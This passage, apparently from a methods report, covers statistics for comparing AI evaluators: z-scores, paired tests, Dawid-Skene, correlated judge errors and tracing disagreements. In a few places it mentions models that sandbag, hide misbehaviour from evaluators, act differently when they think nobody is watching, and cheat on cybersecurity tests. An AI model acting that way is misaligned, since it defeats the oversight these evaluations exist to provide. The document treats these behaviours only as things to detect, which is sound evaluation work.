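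Scoring against a known answer can give a meaningful result with any number of participants, even one. *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* (Kuselman and Fajgelj, 2010) covers chemistry schemes with fewer than 30 laboratories. It recommends an independent assigned value and a permitted standard deviation from outside the round. With both, the z-score works exactly as it does in a large scheme. For a field as small as AI evaluation, this is a strong reason to fund test models with known answers before recruiting more participants.

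### Comparing two evaluators on the same questions

On GSM8K, the pilot's set of school maths problems, the US reported 96.4 ± 0.5 and the UK 94.8 ± 0.6. The network's report doesn't define the ± figures, but the number of questions settles what they are. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 1,319 test questions:

- For the US, √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319) is 0.51 points.
- For the UK, √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319) is 0.61 points.

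The ± figures are therefore standard errors. If they had been 95% intervals, they would have been about twice as large.

The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is √(0.51² + 0.61²), or 0.80. The gap of 1.6 points is 2.0 times that, which is at the usual threshold for ruling out chance. This calculation assumes that each institute drew its own set of questions, but both used the same test, so a better analysis compares their results question by question.

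The scores imply that the model got about 48 questions wrong in the US run and 69 in the UK run, a difference of 21. Questions with the same outcome in both runs reveal nothing about which set-up is better, so only the others count. If the two set-ups were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour the UK as the US. The gap divided by its standard error is then roughly:

(right only in the US run − right only in the UK run) / √(right only in the US run + right only in the UK run)

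The top line is 21 in every case. The bottom line depends on how many questions the model got wrong in both runs, a number the network didn't publish.

| Wrong in both runs | Right only in the US run | Right only in the UK run | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 48 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 39 | 18 | 2.8 |
| 48 | 21 | 0 | 4.6 |

Chance is a plausible explanation only if the model failed almost entirely different questions in the two runs. That would be odd, since some questions are harder than others and the answer key may be wrong for a few. The 1.6-point gap is therefore more likely to reflect a real difference in set-up than the published uncertainties suggest. Still, with a permitted standard deviation of 4 points, the gap would change a z-score by only 0.4.

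*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, and calls the reduction in variance "free". *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates its size. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant at the usual level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain from pairing is larger when the two sets of results are more alike, so it should be larger still for two evaluators testing a single model.

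A paired comparison needs results for every question, so the protocol should require evaluators to submit them. The standard errors above apply to what NIST's *New Report* calls generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. They are too large for accuracy on the benchmark itself.

Comparing ten evaluators means comparing 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level about two of those pairs would appear to differ by chance alone. Questions can also be related. SQuAD has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so its 11,873 questions carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions would. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) handles both problems with one statistical model that has a term for each AI model and each group of questions.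 An organiser could use it to compare evaluators by replacing the terms for AI models with terms for evaluators.

### Yes-or-no findings

Many safety findings are not numbers. An evaluator may conclude that a model hides its abilities or that it doesn't, and there is no distance from the right answer to put into a z-score. The organiser has to count right and wrong verdicts over many models instead:

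- The detection rate is the share of faulty models that the evaluator flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags.

In the first phase of the UK sandbagging game, the blue team's detection rate was 50% (one of two) and its false-alarm rate was 100% (three of three).

A verdict gives much less information than a score, so the organiser needs many test models. Suppose an evaluator passes if it finds at least 8 of 10 faulty models. If it has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, its chances of finding exactly 8, 9 and 10 are 19%, 39% and 35%, so it passes 93% of the time. An evaluator with a 60% chance of finding each model passes 17% of the time. The next table keeps the pass mark at 80%, except in the first row, where there is only one faulty model and the evaluator must find it.

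| Faulty models | Pass mark | A 90% detector passes | A 60% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% |
| 30 | 24 | 97% | 2% |

One test model isn't enough to tell the two evaluators apart. If an organiser initially thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be either kind, a correct detection raises the probability that it is the better one only from 50% to 60%. Ten models are enough to catch most weak evaluators, but not to measure an evaluator's detection rate precisely. If an evaluator finds 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 44% to 97%. An evaluator with a true rate of 75% would pass about half the time.

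Measuring the false-alarm rate takes a similar number of clean models. An evaluator that raises no false alarms on ten clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of about 26%, because an evaluator with that rate would raise none on ten models about 5% of the time. If it raises none on 30 clean models, the rate could still be about 10%.

The organiser should set a pass mark for both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose an evaluator must find at least 8 of 10 faulty models and flag no more than 2 of 10 clean ones. An evaluator with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would pass both 86% of the time, while one that guessed by tossing a coin would do so about three times in 1,000. The good evaluator would still fail about one round in seven, which is a reason to retest an evaluator that fails, using new models, before drawing conclusions.

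These calculations assume that each model is a separate test. If all ten faulty models have the same planted behaviour, an evaluator that doesn't think to look for it will miss all ten, and the organiser has in effect run only one test. Ten models with different behaviours, planted by different methods, make a much better test than ten variations on one.

Even an evaluator with good detection and false-alarm rates can also be wrong in most of its alarms when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models that clients submit have a certain fault. An evaluator with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 9 of the faulty models and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. In a test where half the models are faulty, 90% of its alarms would be correct. Clients who will act on alarms need a fairly precise estimate of the false-alarm rate,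 so the organiser may want to include more clean models than faulty ones in the test.

The organiser can sometimes avoid the problem by asking evaluators for a number. For example, if a planted fault makes a model sabotage 30% of certain tasks, evaluators can estimate that rate, and the organiser can calculate a z-score for each estimate.

### When the participants supply the assigned value

An organiser without an independent answer may take the assigned value from the participants' own results. One bad result can move an ordinary average a long way. The five scores from the introduction, 58, 60, 61, 63 and 75, have a mean of 63.4, which is higher than four of them. Chemists use robust averages, which limit the influence of extreme results. The simplest is the median, or middle score, which is 61 here and would still be 61 if the 75 were 95.

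The Huber mean uses more of the data than the median does. The analyst starts from the median, moves any result more than 1.5 robust standard deviations away to that limit, recalculates the average and the spread, and repeats until both stop changing. Thompson and colleagues prefer it to the median when results are roughly symmetrical. But for these five scores it is about 63, hardly better than the ordinary mean, because the 75 inflates the spread used to decide which scores are extreme. Kuselman and Fajgelj note that statisticians don't usually recommend robust methods for fewer than 20 participants.

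Robust averages protect against a few bad results, but not against a mistake that most participants share. In the earlier case of the nine faulty tasks, three evaluators reported 60, 61 and 62, and the one that repaired the tasks reported the correct value, 70. With a permitted standard deviation of 4, the choice of assigned value reverses the verdicts:

| Result | z against the median (61.5) | z against the correct value (70) |
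|---|---|---|
| 60 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| 61 | −0.1 | −2.3 |
| 62 | 0.1 | −2.0 |
| 70 | 2.1 | 0 |

Chemists know about this danger and still take assigned values from participants' results more often than from any other source. Thompson and colleagues report that these values are usually very close to reliable reference values, and that a bias across the whole group is rare except in small groups that all use the same method. AI evaluators fit that exception quite well, because there are few of them and they often share benchmarks, harnesses and judge models.

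Small groups also make the average uncertain. The mean of the pilot's three SQuAD scores has a standard uncertainty of 4.7/√3, or 2.7 points. Under the limit of 0.3, an organiser could use this mean only if the permitted standard deviation were about 9 points, and an evaluator 18 points off would then still be acceptable. Thompson and colleagues consider the uncertainty undesirably high with fewer than about 15 participants, and Kuselman and Fajgelj advise small schemes to avoid such averages.

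The organiser should plot the results before calculating any average. If five evaluators report about 73 and another five about 83, the average is 78, which none of them reported. Two clusters like these probably mean that the evaluators used two methods, such as prompting with and without step-by-step reasoning. If independent evidence shows which method is right for the target quantity, the organiser can use that cluster's value as the assigned value. Otherwise, Thompson and colleagues recommend not scoring anyone for that round, though participants may still find a summary of the results useful.

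## Judging reliability when the right answer is unknown

An organiser who doesn't know the right answers can still compare the evaluators' verdicts item by item. Suppose three evaluators read the same 1,000 transcripts and decide whether the model broke a rule in each one. Their patterns of agreement give some evidence of who is reliable, but the organiser has to make assumptions to interpret it.

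### What agreement alone can show

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out that two experts who disagree can't both be completely correct, whereas complete agreement rules nothing out, since both experts may be right every time or wrong every time.

When two evaluators give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong, so the organiser can calculate a minimum error rate from how often they disagree. If they disagree on 34% of the transcripts, their error rates must add up to at least 34%, so at least one of them is wrong on 17% or more. The disagreement rate doesn't show which one, and it sets no useful upper limit on their error rates, because they could both be wrong on many of the transcripts where they agree.

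### Dawid and Skene's method

With three or more evaluators, the organiser can go further. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. One of their examples had five anaesthetists rating the same patients' fitness for surgery. For AI evaluators, the calculation would go like this:

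1. Take the majority verdict on each transcript as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each evaluator with the provisional answers to estimate how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses a violation.
3. Work out new provisional answers, as probabilities, giving more weight to the evaluators that now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

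The result can differ from a majority vote, because two weak evaluators no longer automatically outvote a strong one.

The method assumes that each transcript has one correct answer, that each evaluator's error rates are stable across transcripts, and that most evaluators do better than chance. The most important assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes, is that evaluators' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. If one evaluator gets a transcript wrong, that must not make another more likely to get it wrong.

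At least three evaluators are needed to get as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Each evaluator has two unknown error rates, and the share of transcripts with a real violation is also unknown. With two evaluators, there are five unknowns, but the frequencies of the four possible combinations of verdicts give only three independent numbers. With three evaluators, there are seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight combinations give seven independent numbers.

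Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, applied the method to three radiologists who had looked for thickened lung linings in chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. They estimated the radiologists' false-alarm rates at 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%, and their miss rates at 24%, 36% and 25%. The second radiologist seemed the weakest, but Walter and Irwig warned that this radiologist might have been using different criteria, or that the other two might have been making the same mistakes. The miss rates were also very uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men had the condition. Estimates of how often AI evaluators miss rare misbehaviour would be uncertain for the same reason.

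### A worked example with three evaluators

The calculation is simpler if each evaluator is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, so that a single accuracy describes it. Two evaluators with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling this and subtracting one gives:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

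Each factor on the right is 0 for an evaluator that guesses and 1 for one that is always right, so it works as a skill score. Suppose the organiser observes these agreement rates:

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 86% | 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |

Each number in the last column is the product of two skill scores. Multiplying the two that involve evaluator 1 and dividing by the third leaves evaluator 1's skill score squared:

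0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32 = 0.81

Its skill score is therefore 0.9, and its accuracy is (1 + 0.9)/2, or 95%. The same steps give the other two evaluators skill scores of 0.8 and 0.4, or accuracies of 90% and 70%. The organiser has ranked all three without knowing any of the correct answers. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, gives an equivalent formula, and *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) builds a method for larger groups from the same comparisons among three evaluators.

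Squaring hides the sign, so skill scores of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.4 fit as well as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The negative scores would mean that the evaluators are right only 5%, 10% and 30% of the time. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) resolve this in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* by assuming that most evaluators do better than chance. That is normally safe, but it could fail if the organiser has deliberately collected difficult cases, such as transcripts in which a model hides its misbehaviour well enough to fool most evaluators.

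The method also needs many items. With 100 transcripts, each estimated accuracy in this example would have a standard error of about 5 points, too large to reliably distinguish an evaluator that is 95% accurate from one that is 90% accurate. With 1,000 transcripts, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The method therefore suits verdicts on transcripts or individual answers but is of little use for verdicts on whole models, since a comparison may include only ten or twenty models.

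### When two evaluators share a flaw

Now suppose evaluators 2 and 3 use the same judge model, and it overlooks the same violations for both of them. Their accuracies are still 90% and 70%, but they are both wrong on 7.5% of the transcripts instead of the 3% that independence would produce. Their agreement rises from 66% to 75%, while their agreement with evaluator 1 stays the same. The organiser, unaware of the shared judge, repeats the calculation:

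| Evaluator | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if 2 and 3 share the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 75% |

The best evaluator falls to second place, and evaluator 2 appears perfect. Walter and Irwig described the same danger among clinicians, who are likely to misclassify the same patients if they have had similar training. Evaluators can make the same mistakes even without sharing a judge model. If some transcripts are borderline and others obvious, all the evaluators will tend to make their mistakes on the borderline ones.

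The mistake can't be detected from the three agreement rates, because some set of three accuracies will nearly always fit them. If evaluators 2 and 3 had agreed 76% of the time, the method would have put evaluator 2's accuracy above 100%, which would have shown that something was wrong. Platanios and colleagues have a version for errors that aren't independent. It searches for the error rates that fit the agreement rates while keeping the errors as independent as possible, and on two real data sets its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true values. It would not help here, because the wrong accuracies already fit the data with fully independent errors.

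With a fourth evaluator, the organiser can check whether the errors are independent. If they all are, multiplying the last-column numbers for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 must give the same result as for pairs 1–3 and 2–4, or pairs 1–4 and 2–3. Suppose the fourth evaluator is 85% accurate and its errors are unrelated to the others'. The first two products are both 0.20, but the third is 0.32, so the organiser knows that some errors are related. The mismatch could come from pair 2–3 or pair 1–4, and the agreement rates fit both explanations exactly. The organiser needs a fifth, unrelated evaluator to tell which pair is responsible. Walter and Irwig add that such tests may miss real dependence, and that a poor fit can have other causes, such as observers who improve as they go along.

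With more evaluators, a small group that shares errors produces a recognisable second pattern in the table of agreements. Parisi and colleagues showed this for a "cartel" of classifiers that all tend towards the same wrong answers, and their method is largely unaffected by a small cartel. But if most of the evaluators use the same faulty judge, the cartel is the majority, and the organiser can't tell from the pattern which group has the flaw.

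### How much ten evaluators are worth

Related errors also weaken an average of scores. Suppose each evaluator's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum of n errors contains n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

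The second term shrinks as evaluators join, but the first never does. The average of n independent results would have a variance of σ²/n, so the organiser can ask how many independent evaluators would do as well:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For ten evaluators with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Evaluators | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
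| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

When the correlation between evaluators is 0.5, a hundred evaluators are barely better than ten. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same formulas to committees of AI judges and warns that a panel can grow more confident while staying almost as biased as a single member.

Shared errors can make the average of several evaluators' results look more reliable than it is. Suppose each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of 0.5. The average of ten evaluators' results then has a standard deviation of 3.0 points. But the organiser sees only how much the ten results differ from each other, and the shared error shifts them all by the same amount. The results would typically have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and dividing by √10 in the usual way gives an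 uncertainty of 0.9 points, less than a third of the true figure.

Collecting more results of the same kind won't correct an error that all the judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that judges' scores and disagreements can't identify such an error without an outside reference or further assumptions. Shared error can be large. In *Wrong Together* (2026), several AI models simulated people's answers to survey-type questions in different countries, and 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all the models.

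### Evidence that AI judges make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured the correlation between the errors of AI evaluators as organisations, but there is plenty of evidence about the language models they use as judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. But more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This matters because evaluators generally want the most accurate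 judge they can get.

Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. A judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It marked down models more accurate than itself, because it rejected correct answers that it would not have given. Two evaluators who use the same judge on a stronger new model could therefore agree on a score that is too low.

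When the right answer is unknown, using a panel of several judges helps less than one might hope, because judges often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors had been independent. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time.

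Different prompts and a higher temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a simple majority vote on these questions (70.7% against 72.0%), though it did slightly better on another set. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but on ambiguous questions a judge that disagrees with most people isn't necessarily wrong. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Simulated panels of ten people, drawn from the same answers, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8.

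Choosing judges from different companies is a common precaution, but the three most closely related pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the precaution can disappoint even when it does reduce the correlation. The rate at which two judges both accept a false claim is:

joint error rate = e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

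Here e₁ and e₂ are the judges' separate error rates on false claims. The first term is how often both judges would be wrong by chance, and only the second depends on the correlation. In one set of measurements, based on the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the joint error rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, the joint error rate rose slightly. An evaluator may therefore gain more by adding a more accurate judge than by adding one from a different family.

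These studies don't establish how closely two institutes' errors are related. An institute's result also depends on its own staff, prompts and scaffold, and people may check part of the grading, all of which should reduce the correlation. Shared tasks and harnesses would increase it. The protocol requires evaluators to stay apart until they submit, which prevents copying, but they can still choose the same judge model. If ten evaluators all grade with one judge, an organiser should therefore treat their results as closer to one measurement than ten on anything the judge decides.

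### The lone dissenter who is right

In the three-evaluator example, evaluator 1 sometimes disagrees with both of the others. How often it is right in those cases depends on whether the others' errors are independent:

| | 1 is right, 2 and 3 wrong | 1 is wrong, 2 and 3 right | Share of dissents in which 1 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.9% of transcripts | 3.2% | 48% |
| 2 and 3 share the flaw | 7.1% | 3.4% | 68% |

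When errors are independent, the dissenter is right about half the time, but with the shared flaw it is right about twice as often as it is wrong. In the shared-flaw case, Dawid and Skene's method would reject every one of evaluator 1's dissents, because it has estimated that evaluator 2 is never wrong.

A majority vote can miss a correct answer that at least one voter gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, and nobody could have picked out the right model for each question without an answer key. Most dissenters in an ordinary comparison are probably mistaken, so an organiser needs a way to identify the ones who are right.

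The quickest way to judge a dissenting evaluator's claim is to ask for evidence that others can check. For example, an evaluator who says that a task is broken can show a working script that the automatic check rejected because it was in the wrong folder. Once the others have seen it, the number of evaluators on each side no longer matters. A claim that a model has a hidden tendency is just as easy to check if the evaluator supplies a prompt that reliably triggers it. Proving that a model doesn't have a fault is harder, so when a dissenter denies a fault that everyone else reports, the others should produce the evidence.

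Recalculating results from published archives has exposed errors that were not apparent from the scores. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that never ran, a cost that the software counted twice and an action that the agent had not taken, all of which an outsider found this way. The cases come from only two leaderboards, so they don't show how common such errors are.

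If the evidence is unclear, the organiser can try a method that is unlikely to have the same flaw. When every evaluator in the majority used a judge model, people should grade the disputed transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Adding a judge from another company would be a weaker test, for the reasons Kohli found. For factual questions, a grader can look up the sources. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a panel's verdict against sources only when the judges are likely to have missed the same false claim.

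Gorbett and colleagues tested a check that needs no answer key. They gave models pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, and asked about each claim separately. If two models accept both claims, both have certainly made an error. In the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. An organiser could apply it to judge models by asking whether answer A is better than answer B and, separately, whether B is better than A. The check can't catch a judge that is consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

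The most dependable remedy is a small set of items with known answers. These can be test models with planted behaviours, or ordinary transcripts that a panel of experts has examined carefully. The organiser should choose items of two kinds:

- **Items on which one evaluator dissented.** With the shared flaw, evaluator 1 would dissent alone on about 105 of the 1,000 transcripts. If experts examined 50 of those, they would side with it on about 34. The 95% confidence interval, roughly 53% to 80%, would be enough to show that the majority is not the safer guide on these items.
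- **Items on which everyone agreed.** An error that all the evaluators share can only be here, and nobody will dispute it. If 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, as in Kohli's panel, a random sample of 30 would have a 94% chance of containing at least one error.

Experts can't always determine whether a finding is correct. If one evaluator reports that a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, and no one can reproduce or refute this, the organiser should publish the finding as unresolved and keep the evaluator's sealed submission. Treating the majority verdict as correct would penalise the dissenter before anyone knew who was right, and evaluators who expected this would have a reason to withhold unusual findings.

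## Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When two evaluators' scores differ by more than the protocol allows, the organiser needs to find out why before blaming either evaluator. There are six possible causes, and only some count against an evaluator.

| Cause | Example | Does it count against an evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The model happened to do better in one set of runs | No, unless the evaluator understated its uncertainty |
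| Fault in execution | An evaluator tested the wrong version, or its software cut off long answers | Yes |
| Elicitation | One evaluator gave the model better tools | Yes, if the protocol asked for the model's best performance |
| Scoring | One judge model accepted answers that another rejected | Yes, if the protocol or the facts settle which was right |
| What was measured | One evaluator counted single attempts and another the best of three | No, if the protocol allowed both readings |
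| The model's behaviour | The model behaved better in a set-up that looked like a test | No, unless the evaluator claimed that its result would hold elsewhere |

One way to tell a fault from a deliberate choice, which can be hard, is to show the evaluator the setting and ask whether the evaluator would defend it. Nobody would have defended the parsing error behind Singapore's first maths score in the 2024 pilot, so it was a fault in execution, even though it occurred in the scoring.

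### Six steps, starting with the cheapest

1. Test whether the gap exceeds chance, using the repeated runs. If it doesn't, the organiser can stop, although the evaluators may simply have done too few runs to reveal a real difference. Statistics help little when there are very few tasks. The software presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports none for fewer than 15 items.
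2. Confirm the model version and settings, including the provider, temperature, token limit and reasoning effort. If the check questions gave different results, the evaluators may not have tested the same model, and they should fix that and rerun before going further. Matching results rule out the wrong version and most faults in the service, but not a fault that affects only very long tasks.
3. Compare the results item by item. This seldom proves a cause, but it narrows the search.
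4. Read the transcripts where the verdicts differ. If the model gave equivalent answers and only one passed, the cause is scoring. If the answers differ, the cause lies in how the evaluators ran the model, or in chance.
5. Exchange code and logs. This usually produces a long list of differences, most of them harmless. If the evaluators find none, they should suspect the service or the computers they used.
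6. Rerun the test with one component swapped at a time. If the gap closes when B uses A's scaffold, the scaffold is responsible for it. If no single swap closes it, there are probably several causes.

An explanation is complete only when correcting the supposed cause closes the gap between the evaluators' results. Without this check, the evaluators may find one embarrassing bug and stop looking, even if it accounts for only 3 points of a 16-point gap.

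In the third step, the pattern of failures is often revealing:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The tasks they disagree on also vary between each evaluator's own runs | Chance |
| One evaluator fails every task that needs a web browser | A missing or broken tool |
| One evaluator fails mainly on tasks with long answers | A token or time limit |
| One evaluator scores somewhat lower on every type of task | Elicitation, or a stricter scoring rule |

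If each evaluator ran every task five times, the best transcripts to read first are from tasks the model completed every time for one evaluator and never for the other. Chance rarely produces such a split. Even for a task the model completes half the time, the probability is only 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 500.

The evaluators should read transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones. When UK AISI analysed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it found that every model had tried to cheat in some runs. The evaluator that reported the higher score may therefore have left open a loophole that the other had closed.

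### LLaMA's MMLU scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's paper. The test was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the company's investigation of the gap.

Three programs for running MMLU were in use. The LLaMA team had adapted the original one, from the Berkeley researchers who created the test. The leaderboard used a harness from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and Stanford University had a third program, HELM. Hugging Face ran all three on the same eight models, including these five:

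| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The prompts differed by only a few words. For instance, EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The scoring differed more:

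- The original program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as its answer. The model could get the question right even if it would rather have written something else entirely.
- HELM required the model to actually produce the right letter.
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

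EleutherAI's harness scored the best model about 15 points lower but some of the weakest 7 to 10 points higher. Those weak models otherwise scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The harness also ranked Falcon 40B above LLaMA 65B. No fixed correction could therefore have converted one set of scores into another.

Hugging Face changed the prompt and the scoring together, so its comparison doesn't separate their effects. Falcon 40B lost only 3 points, which suggests there was also a problem specific to LLaMA. Leaderboard users found one in how the harness split text into tokens. The disagreement therefore seems to have come from both a defensible difference in scoring and an error in running the test.

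EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. That made the scores comparable but didn't establish that the original program was the best. Hugging Face pointed out that restricting a model's answers to four letters gives it a hint, which may help weak models too much. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still found problems with comparing MMLU scores, and introduced a leaderboard that used standardised prompts and published every prompt and answer, so outsiders can compare items and read transcripts without asking for access.

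### Which component to suspect first

Small changes of prompt now matter less on simple tests. Epoch AI looked at four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, and found four different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures with a gpt-oss model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread within what chance could produce. Epoch also saw scores vary about this much when the set-up stayed the same. That is better evidence of chance than the small number of questions, which Epoch cites, because every run used the same questions.

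Scaffolds have a much larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Epoch reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. If two evaluators' scores for an agent differ by 10 points, they should therefore swap scaffolds before they experiment with wording. On a question-and-answer test, the scoring and the token limit are better places to start.

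Evaluators can also run different sets of problems under the same benchmark name. According to Epoch, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model scored 70% on those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

### A worked swap

In this invented example, evaluators A and B each test the same model on 100 tasks, five times. A reports 70% and B reports 54%. They agree to try every combination of three components: who runs the test (with that evaluator's staff, computers and connection to the model), whose harness gives the model the tasks, and whose scorer marks the answers. The eight combinations require only four sets of runs, because both scorers can mark the same saved answers.

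| Who ran the test | Harness | Score with A's scorer | Score with B's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's | 70 | 68 |
| A | B's | 66 | 56 |
| B | A's | 68 | 66 |
| B | B's | 64 | 54 |

A component's main effect is the difference it makes on average, across all combinations of the others:

- Who ran the test: the four scores from A's runs average 65 and the four from B's average 63, a difference of 2 points.
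- Harness: the averages are 68 with A's and 60 with B's, a difference of 8 points.
- Scorer: the averages are 67 with A's and 61 with B's, a difference of 6 points.

These effects add up to the original gap of 16 points. The first two each have a standard error of about 2 points, by the earlier calculation for repeated runs. Who ran the test may therefore make no difference, but the harness almost certainly does. Random variation between runs can't explain the scorer's effect, because both scorers marked the same answers.

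The averages hide an interaction, meaning that the scorer's effect depends on the harness. B's scorer is only 2 points stricter than A's on answers from A's harness, but 10 points stricter on answers from B's harness. Perhaps B's harness lets the model add an explanation after its answer, and B's scorer reads only the last line and so misses the answer.

The swaps can't show which scorer is right, since A's might be too lenient with long answers. The evaluators have to read the transcripts to find out. If B's scorer is at fault, the fair comparison uses A's scorer throughout, and the gap shrinks from 16 points to 6 (70 against 64). B would then have an execution error to correct. Of the remaining 6 points, 4 come from the harness, possibly because A's prompts are better, and 2 may be chance.

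Swapping components into only one evaluator's set-up would have been misleading. In B's set-up, switching to A's harness adds 12 points, switching to A's scorer adds 10, and having A run the test adds 2. These effects add up to 24 points, but the gap is only 16. In A's set-up, the opposite swaps remove only 4, 2 and 2 points, a total of 8. Making the swaps in both set-ups covers all eight combinations and shows that the components interact.

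### Estimating several causes at once

With five components and two versions of each, a full swap design has 32 combinations. A hierarchical model is a statistical model that can work with incomplete and uneven data instead. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework for building such models, developed at UK AISI. To compare evaluators, an organiser could use a model like this:

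log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + evaluator + harness + scorer + task

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the terms on the right add up to. The software estimates all the terms together from the individual attempts and gives a range of plausible values for each. An extra term for each pairing of harness and scorer would capture the interaction in the worked swap.

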